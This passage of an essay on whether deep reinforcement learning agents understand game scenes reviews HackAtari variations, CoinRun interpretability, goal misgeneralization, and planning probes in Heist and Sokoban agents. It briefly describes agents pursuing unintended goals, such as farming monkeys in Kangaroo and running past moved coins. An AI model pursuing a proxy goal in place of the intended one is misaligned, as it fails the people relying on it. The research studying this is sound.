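The main comparison covered 17 games and 32 variations, according to the list of results (the paper's text gives 30). It included six algorithms that learn from pixels: DQN, three of its descendants, PPO and IMPALA (the training algorithm that the deeper IMPALA network was designed for). It also included several agents that receive objects in some form. The pixel-based agents trained on 200 million frames of the original games and then played the variations without further training.

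Every agent's overall score fell. The table gives the scores of two algorithms and of the people who played the same variations.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
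| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

The human scores come from an online study of 15 games, with one variation of each. Of the 160 people who completed it, the researchers analysed 128 (134 in one passage), or about eight or nine per game. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. Average scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers suspected that the drop in Ms. Pac-Man came from fatigue or from a route that no longer worked in the new maze.

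IMPALA and the SCoBots held up better than the other agents. Across the 17 games, IMPALA's average on the variations stayed above the level of professional game testers. But this average is an interquartile mean, so it may not reflect IMPALA's worst failures. Its score fell by more than half in ten of the 15 games that people also played. The SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, at 20%. They work from objects rather than raw pixels, so a change of colour hardly affects them.

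Some agents also improved. In the shooting game StarGunner, making the flying enemies motionless raised DQN's score from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106.

Most of these variations have nothing to do with the edge of the view, and only the Pong variation directly tests a cue near it. But they show that agents with high scores often have narrow skills, which makes it more plausible that an agent's reliance on the edge is another example of narrow skill.

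### Situations that training could not produce

Changing a game can put an agent in a situation that no sequence of moves would have led to. Witty, Lee and colleagues, in *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), divided the possible states of a game into three groups according to how an agent could get there:

- On-policy states are those the trained agent reaches by its own play.
- Off-policy states are those that some other way of playing would reach.
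- Unreachable states make sense in the game, but no way of playing leads to them.

For on-policy states, they counted an agent as performing well if

|v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ and v\*(s) − v_π(s) < β.

Here v̂(s) is the return that the agent's value function predicts from state s, v_π(s) is the return the agent actually gets, and v\*(s) is the best possible return. The thresholds δ and β are small, so the agent must predict its own results accurately and play nearly as well as possible. The conditions for the other two groups are similar, but apply to every available action.

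A thought experiment shows why unreachable states matter. An agent could store the value of every action in every reachable state in an enormous table. With enough practice, it could play perfectly from any state in the first two groups, but few people would say that it had generalised. Only testing it from an unreachable state, which has no entry in the table, would reveal its failure to generalise.

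| Where the agent fails | What the failure would show | What success there could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy states | It has not learned the task it trained on | A memorised sequence of moves |
| Off-policy states | It depends on its own usual way through the game | A cue that works in every reachable state |
| Unreachable states | It relies on a regularity that the change has broken | A shortcut that this change left intact |

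Different tests expose reliance on the two best-known edge cues. An agent that times its jumps by the clock will fail in off-policy states. If someone else plays the first few seconds of a Sonic level more slowly and then hands over control, the clock no longer matches Sonic's position. But an agent that follows the opponent's paddle in Pong can pass every off-policy test, because the opponent follows the ball however the agent plays. Testing for this shortcut requires an unreachable state, such as one with a motionless opponent.

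Randomly repeating the agent's actions guards against memorised sequences but doesn't prevent this shortcut. The HackAtari agents trained with such repeats, and most of them still failed against the motionless opponent.

Witty and colleagues tested a DQN-type agent in an editable version of Amidar, a game in which the player earns points for crossing each segment of a grid for the first time. They created off-policy states by letting people or other trained agents play the first 100 to 900 steps, or by having the agent make 10 or 20 random moves. They created unreachable states by removing or shifting enemies, adding a segment, filling in up to four segments in advance, or starting the player somewhere new.

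In one example, filling in a single segment cut the agent's reward by a factor of about ten, even though it left the agent with less to do. When segments were filled in or the starting position was changed, the agent mostly stood still and often crossed no segments before the game ended. In both off-policy and unreachable states, its value function predicted higher returns than it got, and the largest overestimates came where its rewards were lowest. This is strong evidence against a general understanding of Amidar, but it comes from one type of agent, always trained from the same starting position. Like the result with the altered score display in the same game, it doesn't show what more varied training would have produced.

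### When the edge contains what the agent needs

The edge of the view sometimes holds the best information, so relying on it doesn't by itself show that an agent fails to understand the game. The evidence so far suggests a lack of understanding only in agents that used a poor cue when a better one was visible.

*Mask Atari for Deep Reinforcement Learning as POMDP Benchmarks* suggests how much an agent can lose without a wide view. Its agents trained with a movable square window, by default 100 pixels wide, which showed about 30% of the 210 by 160 pixel screen. One kind of agent had an ordinary convolutional network, and the other also had a recurrent layer, which can retain information from earlier frames.

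| Game and network | Full view | Limited view | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider, convolutional | 5,486 | 445 | 364 |
| BeamRider, recurrent | 5,215 | 454 | 364 |
| Qbert, convolutional | 9,248 | 549 | 164 |
| Qbert, recurrent | 5,173 | 187 | 164 |
| Breakout, convolutional | 381 | 119 | 1.7 |
| Breakout, recurrent | 369 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

In BeamRider, a game about shooting enemy ships and dodging their fire, both agents fell almost to the level of random play. In Qbert, only the recurrent agent fell that far, but the convolutional one still lost about 96% of its advantage over random play.

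The outer part of the view matters in BeamRider because enemy ships typically fire from about 100 pixels away. When the agent keeps the window on its own ship, it sees bullets arrive but not the ships that fired them, which makes the bullets harder to dodge. Widening the window from 70 to 100 pixels barely changed the score (430 and 427), but widening it to 130 pixels raised the score to 1,498, because the agent could see its own ship and the distant enemies at the same time. An agent that reacts to enemies at the edge of a normal BeamRider screen is therefore doing what the game requires.

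Missing information can't explain the whole loss, however, because these agents also had to learn where to move the window. In Breakout, the two agents had the same limited view, but one scored 119 and the recurrent one scored 0.9, so the recurrent agent must have failed for some reason other than a lack of information. The window also limits the view around a chosen point, so these results concern distant objects in general, not just those at the border of the screen.

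In some games, a wide view helps an agent more than a sharp one. *Learning Actions and Control of Focus of Attention with a Log-Polar-like Sensor* compared two movable windows in Breakout. One covered 50 by 50 pixels at full resolution, giving the agent 2,500 values. The other covered 70 by 70 pixels at half the resolution, giving it 1,225. Agents with the wider, blurrier window learned faster and reached higher scores.

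### What people see away from their gaze

People also rely on parts of the screen they aren't looking at directly. Krauss and Yairi (2026) studied this in *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, using 117 hours of gameplay and gaze recordings from 20 Atari games. They trained networks to predict which of 18 actions a player would take next. Some networks received the whole picture, while others received only the area within about 6 degrees of the player's gaze, with the rest filled in from an average frame.

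The researchers also varied whether each network received gaze maps, which mark where the player had been looking, and whether it received three earlier moments of play, going back about two seconds. They tested six of the eight possible combinations, leaving out the two that would have hidden the periphery without providing gaze maps.

Always guessing the most common action is sometimes right, so the researchers measured each drop in accuracy as a share of the network's advantage over that guess. Suppose the guess is right 40% of the time, a network that sees the whole picture is right 60% of the time, and one that sees it without the periphery is right 53% of the time. The second network has lost 7 points of the 20-point advantage, or 35%.

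| Information removed | Median loss across games |
|---|---|
| Periphery | 35.3% to 43.9% |
| Gaze maps | 2.1% to 2.8% |
| Earlier moments | 1.5% to 15.5% |

The ranges depend on which other inputs the network had. Earlier moments mattered most when the periphery was missing, probably because the full view already contains many clues about what has just happened.

The researchers also grouped moments of play by how well the six networks predicted them. In about 23% of moments, networks with the periphery gave the player's actual action a probability of about 85%, while those without it gave less than 40%. In one example from Space Invaders, a player looks up at the aliens while their ship is under a shield, and moves right to get a clear shot. The networks without the periphery predict that the player will fire immediately, because the shield is outside their view. In another 32.5% of moments,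 the area around the gaze was enough for an accurate prediction.

In this experiment, "periphery" means anything far from the player's gaze, which could be the middle of the screen, so the result is little evidence about the border itself. The networks also identify information that predicts an action, but the player may have acted on something else correlated with it. There were only four players, and no network was given the periphery alone. The periphery may also cover a larger area than the centre. In earlier work on briefly viewed scenes, cited by Krauss and Yairi, peripheral vision contributed more overall, but central vision contributed more when the areas were equal. Still, competent players normally use information far from the main point of interest, so doing this can't in itself be a sign of poor understanding.

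### Whether the Pong agents made a mistake

Someone could defend the Pong agents in the same way. Throughout training, the opponent's paddle was an excellent guide to the ball's height. The agents earned no more reward for watching the ball than for watching the paddle, and the ball flickered. On this view, the agents learned a true fact about the game they trained on, which the researchers then changed.

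This is a good defence of the agents' training performance. An agent that will only ever face the original opponent does almost as well by following its paddle as by following the ball. But anyone who makes this defence also accepts the critics' claim that the agents learned this opponent's habits and didn't learn to return a ball. A person who always watched the opponent's paddle could switch to the ball once the opponent stopped moving, but the agents did not switch, even though the ball was in view throughout.

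The IMPALA agents' results make it harder to attribute the problem to the game alone. These agents trained on the same version of Pong, with the same cue available, but their score fell only from 9 to 6 against the motionless opponent. The uncertainty ranges overlap (7 to 11 and 1 to 10), so the true drop could be close to zero. IMPALA was the second-weakest of the six pixel-based algorithms in normal Pong, so the highest-scoring agents there were not the ones that coped best with the change.

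### What the comparison with people shows

People have an advantage in these tests because they already know about balls, cars and mazes, while the agents have to learn everything from the reward. Experiments by Dubey and colleagues, which kept players from using such knowledge, suggest that it matters a great deal.

The agents practise for 200 million frames, or about 926 hours at 60 frames per second, while people played the original game for less than half an hour before facing the variation. But more practice on an unchanging game may only strengthen a shortcut, so it doesn't make up for the agents' lack of prior knowledge.

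Prior knowledge helps to explain why people adapt better. It doesn't change what the agents learned, and the argument from simplifications doesn't require people and agents to start equal. It uses people's scores mainly to check that a variation is not harder than the original. Even for this purpose, the study has some weaknesses:

- People always played the variation last, so some of their improvement could come from practice.
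- They had 15 minutes to get used to the variation, while the agents could not learn from it at all.
- The sample instructions for Freeway told players about the change ("All cars are stopped").

The way the study measures change also affects the comparison. Like the loss in a masking experiment, the change is a share of the player's original lead over random play, with gains counted as positive. Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO went from 38.6 points above random to 5.6, a loss of 85%, while people went from 5.4 points above random to 8.4, a gain of 55%. Despite the large gap between these percentages, the final scores were only 2.8 points apart, at −15 for PPO and −12.2 for people, who still lost most of the points they played.

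In Boxing, similarly, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1 when the player's colour changed, almost the same as people's score of −0.9. In Space Invaders, PPO's score fell but was still four times as high as people's. So the percentages measure how much of its skill an agent keeps, not whether people play the variation better. In Kangaroo, people did clearly better in both score and percentage.

### Poor adaptation or missing knowledge

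An agent might also fail on a variation of a game because it can't adjust its behaviour, even though it knows about the relevant objects. HackAtari argues that simplifying a game shouldn't require much adjustment. This argument works well for Pong, where returning the ball takes the same movements whether or not the opponent moves, but less well when a change that looks easy to people removes something the agent's whole strategy depended on.

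In Kangaroo, for example, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the lowest floor earns more points than the rescue, and agents tend to learn to do that instead. The simplified version removes the monkeys, which were the agents' main source of points. The agents' scores fall to zero, which shows that they hadn't learned to climb to the joey. It doesn't show that they misunderstood the monkeys, and the original reward had given them a good reason to stay on the lowest floor.

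In Freeway, an agent that has learned to wait for moving cars to pass might wait forever for a stopped one. That would be a serious gap in its behaviour, but the agent could still represent the car's position correctly, so a low score would not show that it had failed to see the car.

Separating recognition regret from decision regret is one way to tell these cases apart. If retraining only the part of the network that chooses the action taught the agent to return the ball or cross the road, the network must already have contained the information it needed. No HackAtari result includes this test, so the scores show that the behaviour is narrow but not what the networks represent. Determining that requires evidence from inside the networks.

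### A criterion for legitimate cues

Whether an edge cue is legitimate depends on the decision it influences, because the same object may matter for one decision and not for another. One test that covers the cases above is to change the thing the cue shows, keep the rest of the game the same, and let the game draw the new picture. If the best action changes, the cue is legitimate for that decision. If the agent's action changes but the best action doesn't, the agent is using a shortcut.

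| Cue | Decision | Change to the game | Does the best action change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | When to jump over a pit | Ten more seconds have passed | No |
| Timer | Whether to go for a distant bonus | Only five seconds are left | Yes |
| Small map | Which way to fly | An aircraft outside the view moves | Yes |
| Approaching enemy | When to dodge | The enemy arrives later | Yes |
| Opponent's paddle in Pong | Where to wait for the ball | The opponent stands elsewhere | No |
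| Opponent's paddle in Pong | Where to aim | The opponent stands elsewhere | Yes |

The two rows for Pong show why people can look at the same saliency map and disagree about whether the agent plays sensibly. The agent may be using the opponent's position to aim, which is legitimate, or to decide where to wait for the ball, which is a shortcut.

The test needs an exception for hidden information. When the ball briefly flickers out of view, the opponent's paddle may be the best available evidence of where it is. Using such indirect evidence is legitimate if nothing else in the observation shows the same thing and the connection holds in every version of the game the agent is supposed to handle. Researchers have to specify those versions before the test. If some versions have opponents that stand still, the paddle is a poor substitute for the ball, even when the ball flickers. The paddle is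 a reasonable substitute if the agent only has to handle the original opponent, but success then doesn't show how it would play against any other.

A timer is usually irrelevant to an agent's ordinary movements. If Sonic is standing in front of a pit, he should jump whether the clock reads 12 seconds or 22. But the clock matters when time is about to run out, because the agent shouldn't pursue a distant bonus that Sonic can't reach before the level ends. The oxygen bar in Seaquest is another useful overlay, because a submarine low on oxygen has to surface.

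A small map normally shows information that a player needs to choose the best action. The radar in Chopper Command shows trucks and aircraft beyond the main view, and the best direction to fly may change when one of those aircraft moves. HackAtari includes a version that empties the radar, although Chopper Command was not among the 17 games in the main comparison. A lower score without the radar would not suggest a lack of understanding, since a good human player would probably also do worse.

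The test must move the aircraft itself, not only its dot on the radar map, because moving the dot alone would mislead even an expert player. Moving the aircraft changes both the dot and the best action. If the agent then turns towards the new position, it is using the map to locate the aircraft. If it keeps flying its old route, it may have learned only that a certain pattern of dots appears at a certain point in the game.

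An enemy entering at the side of the screen passes the test most clearly, because its position determines when the player has to dodge. But an agent can still use a legitimate cue in the wrong way. If the same enemy always appears at the same moment, the agent might start a memorised series of moves as soon as the first pixels show. Researchers could check for this by slowing the enemy down after it appears. An agent that follows the enemy's movement will dodge later, while one that relies on memorised moves will dodge at the usual time and may get hit.

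## Do trained agents represent the objects and layout of a game?

Game scores alone can't show what an agent represents, so researchers also examine the activity inside its network. Scene understanding, as defined earlier, requires that the relevant objects and layout can be read from that activity, that changing the activity changes the behaviour to match, and that the behaviour stays the same when irrelevant parts of the picture change.

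### Finding objects inside a CoinRun agent

In CoinRun, the character starts at the left of a randomly generated level and has to get past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the right end. Researchers trained a small convolutional network for about 2 billion steps. The network received one 64-by-64-pixel frame at a time, including the two squares in the top-left corner that show speed. It failed only about 1 level in 200. The coin is the only source of reward, so the network's value estimate is roughly its estimated chance of finishing the level.

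The researchers wanted to know which parts of the internal activity raise or lower that estimate. Let a be the activity of one hidden layer, and let F be the function by which the rest of the network turns a into a value. Their method, integrated gradients, gives each entry of a the contribution

a · ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα,

where the dot means multiplication entry by entry. The gradient ∇F measures how much the value would change if each entry rose slightly. The method averages this gradient while scaling the activity up from zero to its actual level, and then multiplies by the activity. The contributions add up to F(a) − F(0), so they divide up the whole change in value.

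Suppose a has two entries, 2 for a coin and 3 for a wall, and F multiplies them and divides by 10, which gives 0.6. Using only the gradient at the end point would credit each entry with 0.6, or 1.2 in total. The averaged gradient is half as large, so each entry gets 0.3 and the total is the correct 0.6.

This produces a number for each of the layer's 32 channels at every position in the picture, which is too much to inspect. The researchers reduced it with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of non-negative numbers as a combination of a few patterns of channels. To see what each pattern detects, they collected the patches of game images where it was strongest. When they used four patterns, one detected buzzsaws, one coins, one enemies moving left, and one the character or enemies moving right. The clearest patterns came from the third of the network's five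 convolutional layers.

The patterns also helped to explain individual failures. Because the network has no memory, the character in one level drifted into a buzzsaw that an enemy had briefly hidden. In another level, the platform where the character was about to land moved below the bottom edge of the view, and the character fell short because the agent had lost that information.

### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

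A label such as "buzzsaw detector" is a guess until someone tests it. The researchers did so by editing the network's weights. If v is the direction in the activity that stands for buzzsaws, the edit replaces a with

a − (v·a / ‖v‖²) v,

which removes the part of the activity that lies along v and keeps the rest. The buzzsaw direction lay almost entirely along one channel, so the edit came close to disconnecting that channel from the next layer. The researchers made a second network blind to left-moving enemies in the same way. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each network failed, by the cause of the failure.

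| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to left-moving enemies | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

After the edit, buzzsaw failures rose about 34-fold, while other kinds of failure did not rise. This is good evidence that the agent uses the feature to avoid buzzsaws, but the edit only removes information. The evidence would be stronger if adding the buzzsaw feature to the agent's activity made the character jump over empty ground.

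In the last row, making the buzzsaws invisible raised buzzsaw failures by 31.8 percentage points, while the edit raised them by only 12.4, or about 39% as much. The edited network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Repeating the edit raised the 39% to only about 50% before it damaged the agent's other skills.

If two detectors are each good enough on their own, removing either one changes little, as with the made-up policy that could jump by the timer or by the pits. The 39% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the network's information about buzzsaws the edited feature carries. The same applies to overlays, since an agent that plays on after a timer-reading feature is removed may still be reading the timer through another feature.

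### Units that serve both the scene and the edge

When the researchers factorised the activity itself into 16 patterns, several responded to the border of the picture. They labelled one "velocity info or left edge of screen" and another as the top or right edge. A third seemed to detect either the left end of a platform or the bottom or right of the screen, and they put a question mark after that label. The coin pattern also responded strongly to the horizontal speed square in the corner when the square was white, which means the character is running right at full speed.

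A network can use the same convolutional filter for coins and for the speed square without confusing them. A filter that responds to a coin will also respond to anything similar in the top left corner, where the speed square is. But coins never appear in the left half of the view in normal levels, and the speed square never leaves the top left, so the dense layers can use the position of the response to distinguish speed from a coin.

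A unit that responds to both coins and an overlay makes the network harder to study. A researcher who looked at a few example patches might call it a coin detector and miss its response to the overlay. Removing the coin direction from the whole picture could also disturb the agent's reading of its own speed, and any resulting failures would look like evidence about coins. Limiting the edit to the right half of the view would avoid this.

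It is less clear how much of a coin the network recognises. One popular technique generates an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. In networks trained on photographs, these images often contain recognisable shapes, but beyond the first layer of the CoinRun network they showed only clouds of colour. The researchers think this is because CoinRun requires little visual ability. In their view, an agent only needs to spot certain small configurations of pixels, which are reliable within the game's narrow range of images but unpredictable outside it.

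Two other observations fit this view. In one frame, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80% of the total attribution. In another case, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, briefly raised the estimated chance of success from 95% to 98%, apparently because the network responded to it as if it were a coin. So the objects can be read from the network's activity in ordinary levels, but it is doubtful that the network meets the third condition, robustness to irrelevant detail.

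### How the variety of levels affects what a network encodes

The researchers found readable features only when they trained on many levels. Their diversity hypothesis is that a network will usually develop readable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if the training data vary enough at that level, and not otherwise. CoinRun randomises where objects go, and the network has readable features for objects. But the drawings of those objects hardly vary, and the earlier layers seem to contain mostly memorised colour combinations.

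To test this, they trained two networks on each of seven sets of levels. Two researchers examined eight features from each network and judged whether each feature consistently responded to the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value made sense. The last two columns give the average and range of the four scores for each set of levels.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Readable features, average | Range |
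|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62–64% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67–68% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 73–75% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | about 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97–98% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | about 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | over 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every network completed over 99% of its own training levels, so training performance did not reveal these differences. In a network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly during play, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained, and its features concentrated on irrelevant background objects. The Sonic agent's saliency map similarly highlighted the timer and the clouds.

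The scoring was rough. For one of the two 100-level networks, one researcher judged 53% of the features readable and the other 9%. The two researchers didn't know how many levels each network had seen, but could sometimes guess from the smoothness of its value graph. They also stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear, which could have biased the result. They describe the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as highly unproven. If the hypothesis holds at every level of abstraction, training on randomly generated drawings should have helped, but the generated images were still clouds of colour.

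The rise from about 15% to 85% is large enough that I would not expect better scoring to erase it.

### A coin that the agent can detect but ignores

In CoinRun, going right and getting the coin normally earn the same reward. To separate the two, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on the normal game and then moved the coin to random places (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agents still handled obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Goal misgeneralization" is the term for this kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

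An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the raw success rate is misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with moved coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy with no visual input, which chose at random between running right, jumping right and pressing down while moving right, got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind the agent.

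Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which agents would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin slightly less often, so the coin may have had a small effect.

The published CoinRun network, the one with the coin feature, also ignored the coin in the moved-coin experiment. A feature that responds to coins and raises the value estimate was evidently not enough to make the agent go to the coin.

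Part of the explanation may be that coins and long walls always appear together at the end of a normal level. If the value should rise by 2 points there, the network can assign 1 point to each, or 3 to the coin and −1 to the wall, and both splits fit the training levels equally well. In levels with moved coins, attribution generally no longer gave the coin any positive value, and coins appeared in several patterns, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The apparent coin detector may have depended on the coin's usual surroundings.

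The edge of the view may also help to explain why the agent doesn't turn back after running past a moved coin. In training, the coin enters the view from the right and never reaches the left half of the picture. Once the character has passed a moved coin, the coin is in the left half, where the dense layers were never trained to respond to one. This explanation is an inference from the network's design.

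Langosco and colleagues also found that one output of their network, the policy, had learned to move right, while the other, the value estimate, had learned to assign high value to the end of the level. A map of what raises the value estimate can therefore mislead us about what drives the agent's actions.

A CoinRun agent meets the three conditions well for buzzsaws but poorly for coins. In ordinary levels, the coin can be read from the agent's activity, but the agent's actions hardly depend on the coin.

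Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere. How much variety is needed depends on the game, however. Langosco and colleagues trained other agents in mazes with cheese in the top-right corner, and those agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region in training.

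### How agents choose between objects

Even when an agent goes to an object, it may recognise the object by a single property. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it was later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it relied more on colour than on shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in a much larger experiment. They trained 108 agents from pixels to reach coloured shapes, such as a red cross, in random mazes. Some agents learned one target and others learned two in succession. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. Some pairs included colours and shapes the agent had not seen in training.

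The researchers gave each object a score and modelled the chance that an agent prefers A to B as

σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

An object that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being chosen over it. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did, and crosses stood out most.

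Training did not require these agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, so the result suggests that they respond to stable properties of what is in the maze. It is unclear whether they represent an object as more than a patch with a certain shape, because the experiment measured only behaviour.

A recent analysis examined the internal activity of an agent trained on Heist, another game with random mazes. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The researcher trained a small convolutional network to play the game, then used linear probes, which are simple models that predict a fact from the network's activity. In the layer where the probes worked best, one identified the current target 99.3% of the time.

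The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different strengths, so the keys did not each have a separate channel. Much of the activity was negative in parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and it rose towards zero as the agent collected objects. In one channel, the average activity rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode.

The researcher tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and a different object in each arm. When the channels' activity was set to zero over three arms, the agent always went to the fourth. It still avoided the zeroed arms after the objects were shuffled. So the channels seem to mark places worth visiting more than they mark particular objects.

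Adding a constant to every activation in a later layer changed which key the agent took first. Normally it went for the blue key first in 93% of trials. With 4.8 added, it went for the green key first in 94%, and with 5.8 subtracted, it went for the red key first in 52%. Such large shifts may push the network into states that never occur in play. Zero is within the activations' normal range, so the zeroing experiment is better evidence of how the agent works.

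The evidence from Heist meets the first two conditions fairly well, at least for the one trained network the researcher examined closely. Whether it meets the third is less certain, because when no locks were in the way, the agent mostly stuck to the order it had learned instead of going straight to the gem.

One of the clearest examples of an agent misreading the edge of its view comes from a modified version of Heist. Langosco's team rewarded agents for opening chests with keys, and the game displayed the collected keys in the top-right corner. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the display. It had evidently learned to detect keys, but had not learned enough about the game's layout to know that the display lies outside the maze.

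### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The strongest evidence of a scene representation comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that was not explicitly designed to plan. Its recurrent convolutional network keeps a grid of activity with one position for each square of the board.

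Researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The probes predicted these directions far better from the network's activity than from the picture of the board. The predictions, drawn as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the researchers made the agent wait before its first move.

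To see whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random vectors of similar size instead.

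| Layer altered | Agent's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

When the researchers wrote a particular route into the network, the agent usually took it. This is the kind of evidence that the second condition requires.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. They found that individual channels stand for directions, so a high value in a "right" channel at some square means that a box there will go right. The network starts routes at the boxes and the targets, and its filters extend them square by square from both ends. Walls add negative values, which travel back along a blocked route and erase it. Where two routes compete, the stronger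 one suppresses the other.

Of the network's 96 channels, 59 carried parts of routes. Stopping these channels from passing information from one step to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also tried a random 37 of the 59, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues could also steer the agent better through these channels than through probes. Changing the channels for the agent's own movement produced the intended move in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe's vectors. The gap was smaller for box movement, at 86.3% and 82.5%. They explain that probes also pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan. Reading a fact from a network with a probe is therefore a weaker result than finding the activity that the agent acts on.

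The evidence on the third condition is impressive but comes from selected cases. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the agent's plan adapts to extra boxes or to walls that appear during play. Taufeeque and colleagues' network trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after they strengthened its route-extending filters by a factor of 1.4.

Sokoban's layout is also easy to perceive. Bush and colleagues' agent received a symbolic description of each square rather than pixels, and the other network received a tiny colour image with one pixel per square. Neither had to find objects in a cluttered picture, and neither had a timer or score display it could use instead of the layout. The results show that trial-and-error training can produce a detailed representation of a game's layout, but not how often it does so when an easier cue is on the screen.

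### Probes in Atari games and in a robot's memory

Atari pictures do contain such cues. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) examined IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models (networks that predict a game's next frames). The table shows how well linear probes recovered four facts about Breakout. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and negative values are worse.

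| Source | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first row matters most. A probe can read the paddle and the score directly from the pixels, so finding them inside the network doesn't show that it learned to extract them. The ball's position is better evidence of learning, because a probe could read it only after the networks had processed the pixels.

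IRIS divides each frame into a 4 by 4 grid. When Zhang replaced the code for one cell at a time, the corner cell containing the score and some of the bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the model's predictions. A world model needs that cell because it has to redraw the score in every frame, so this result does not show dependence on the score in the sense used for policies.

Zhang also shifted IRIS's internal activity along the probes' directions and found that larger shifts changed the predictions more. This is a weak test of the second condition, because larger shifts in almost any direction would change the predictions more. A better test would check whether shifting the activity towards "ball further right" makes the model draw the ball further right.

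An agent's memory may also represent layout, especially when the agent has a first-person view and much of the scene is out of sight at any moment. *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) studied a robot trained in simulation to drive to given coordinates. A probe given only the robot's memory could reconstruct a map of the free and blocked space in a 3-metre square around the robot, including doors and glass walls. Another probe predicted the robot's position over the next six seconds or so with an average error of 0.77 metres, which suggests that the robot plans a short way ahead.

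Erasing the memory every 3 seconds lowered the robot's success rate from 100% to 75%, and the robot tended to get stuck in places it had already explored. The size of the drop is a rough estimate because each setup had at most 20 runs. The result also doesn't show that the robot was using the map in particular, because the whole memory was erased, so we still don't know whether the second condition is met.

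The third looks better, since the robot succeeded in 92.5% of runs in a real building after training only in simulation. But it relied mainly on its wheel sensors and depth scans, and much less on the camera image, so its success is weak evidence of what an agent can learn from pixels. The researchers also found no evidence of correct long-term plans. The robot sometimes persisted with routes that a person would quickly have recognized as hopeless.

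### A villager under leaves

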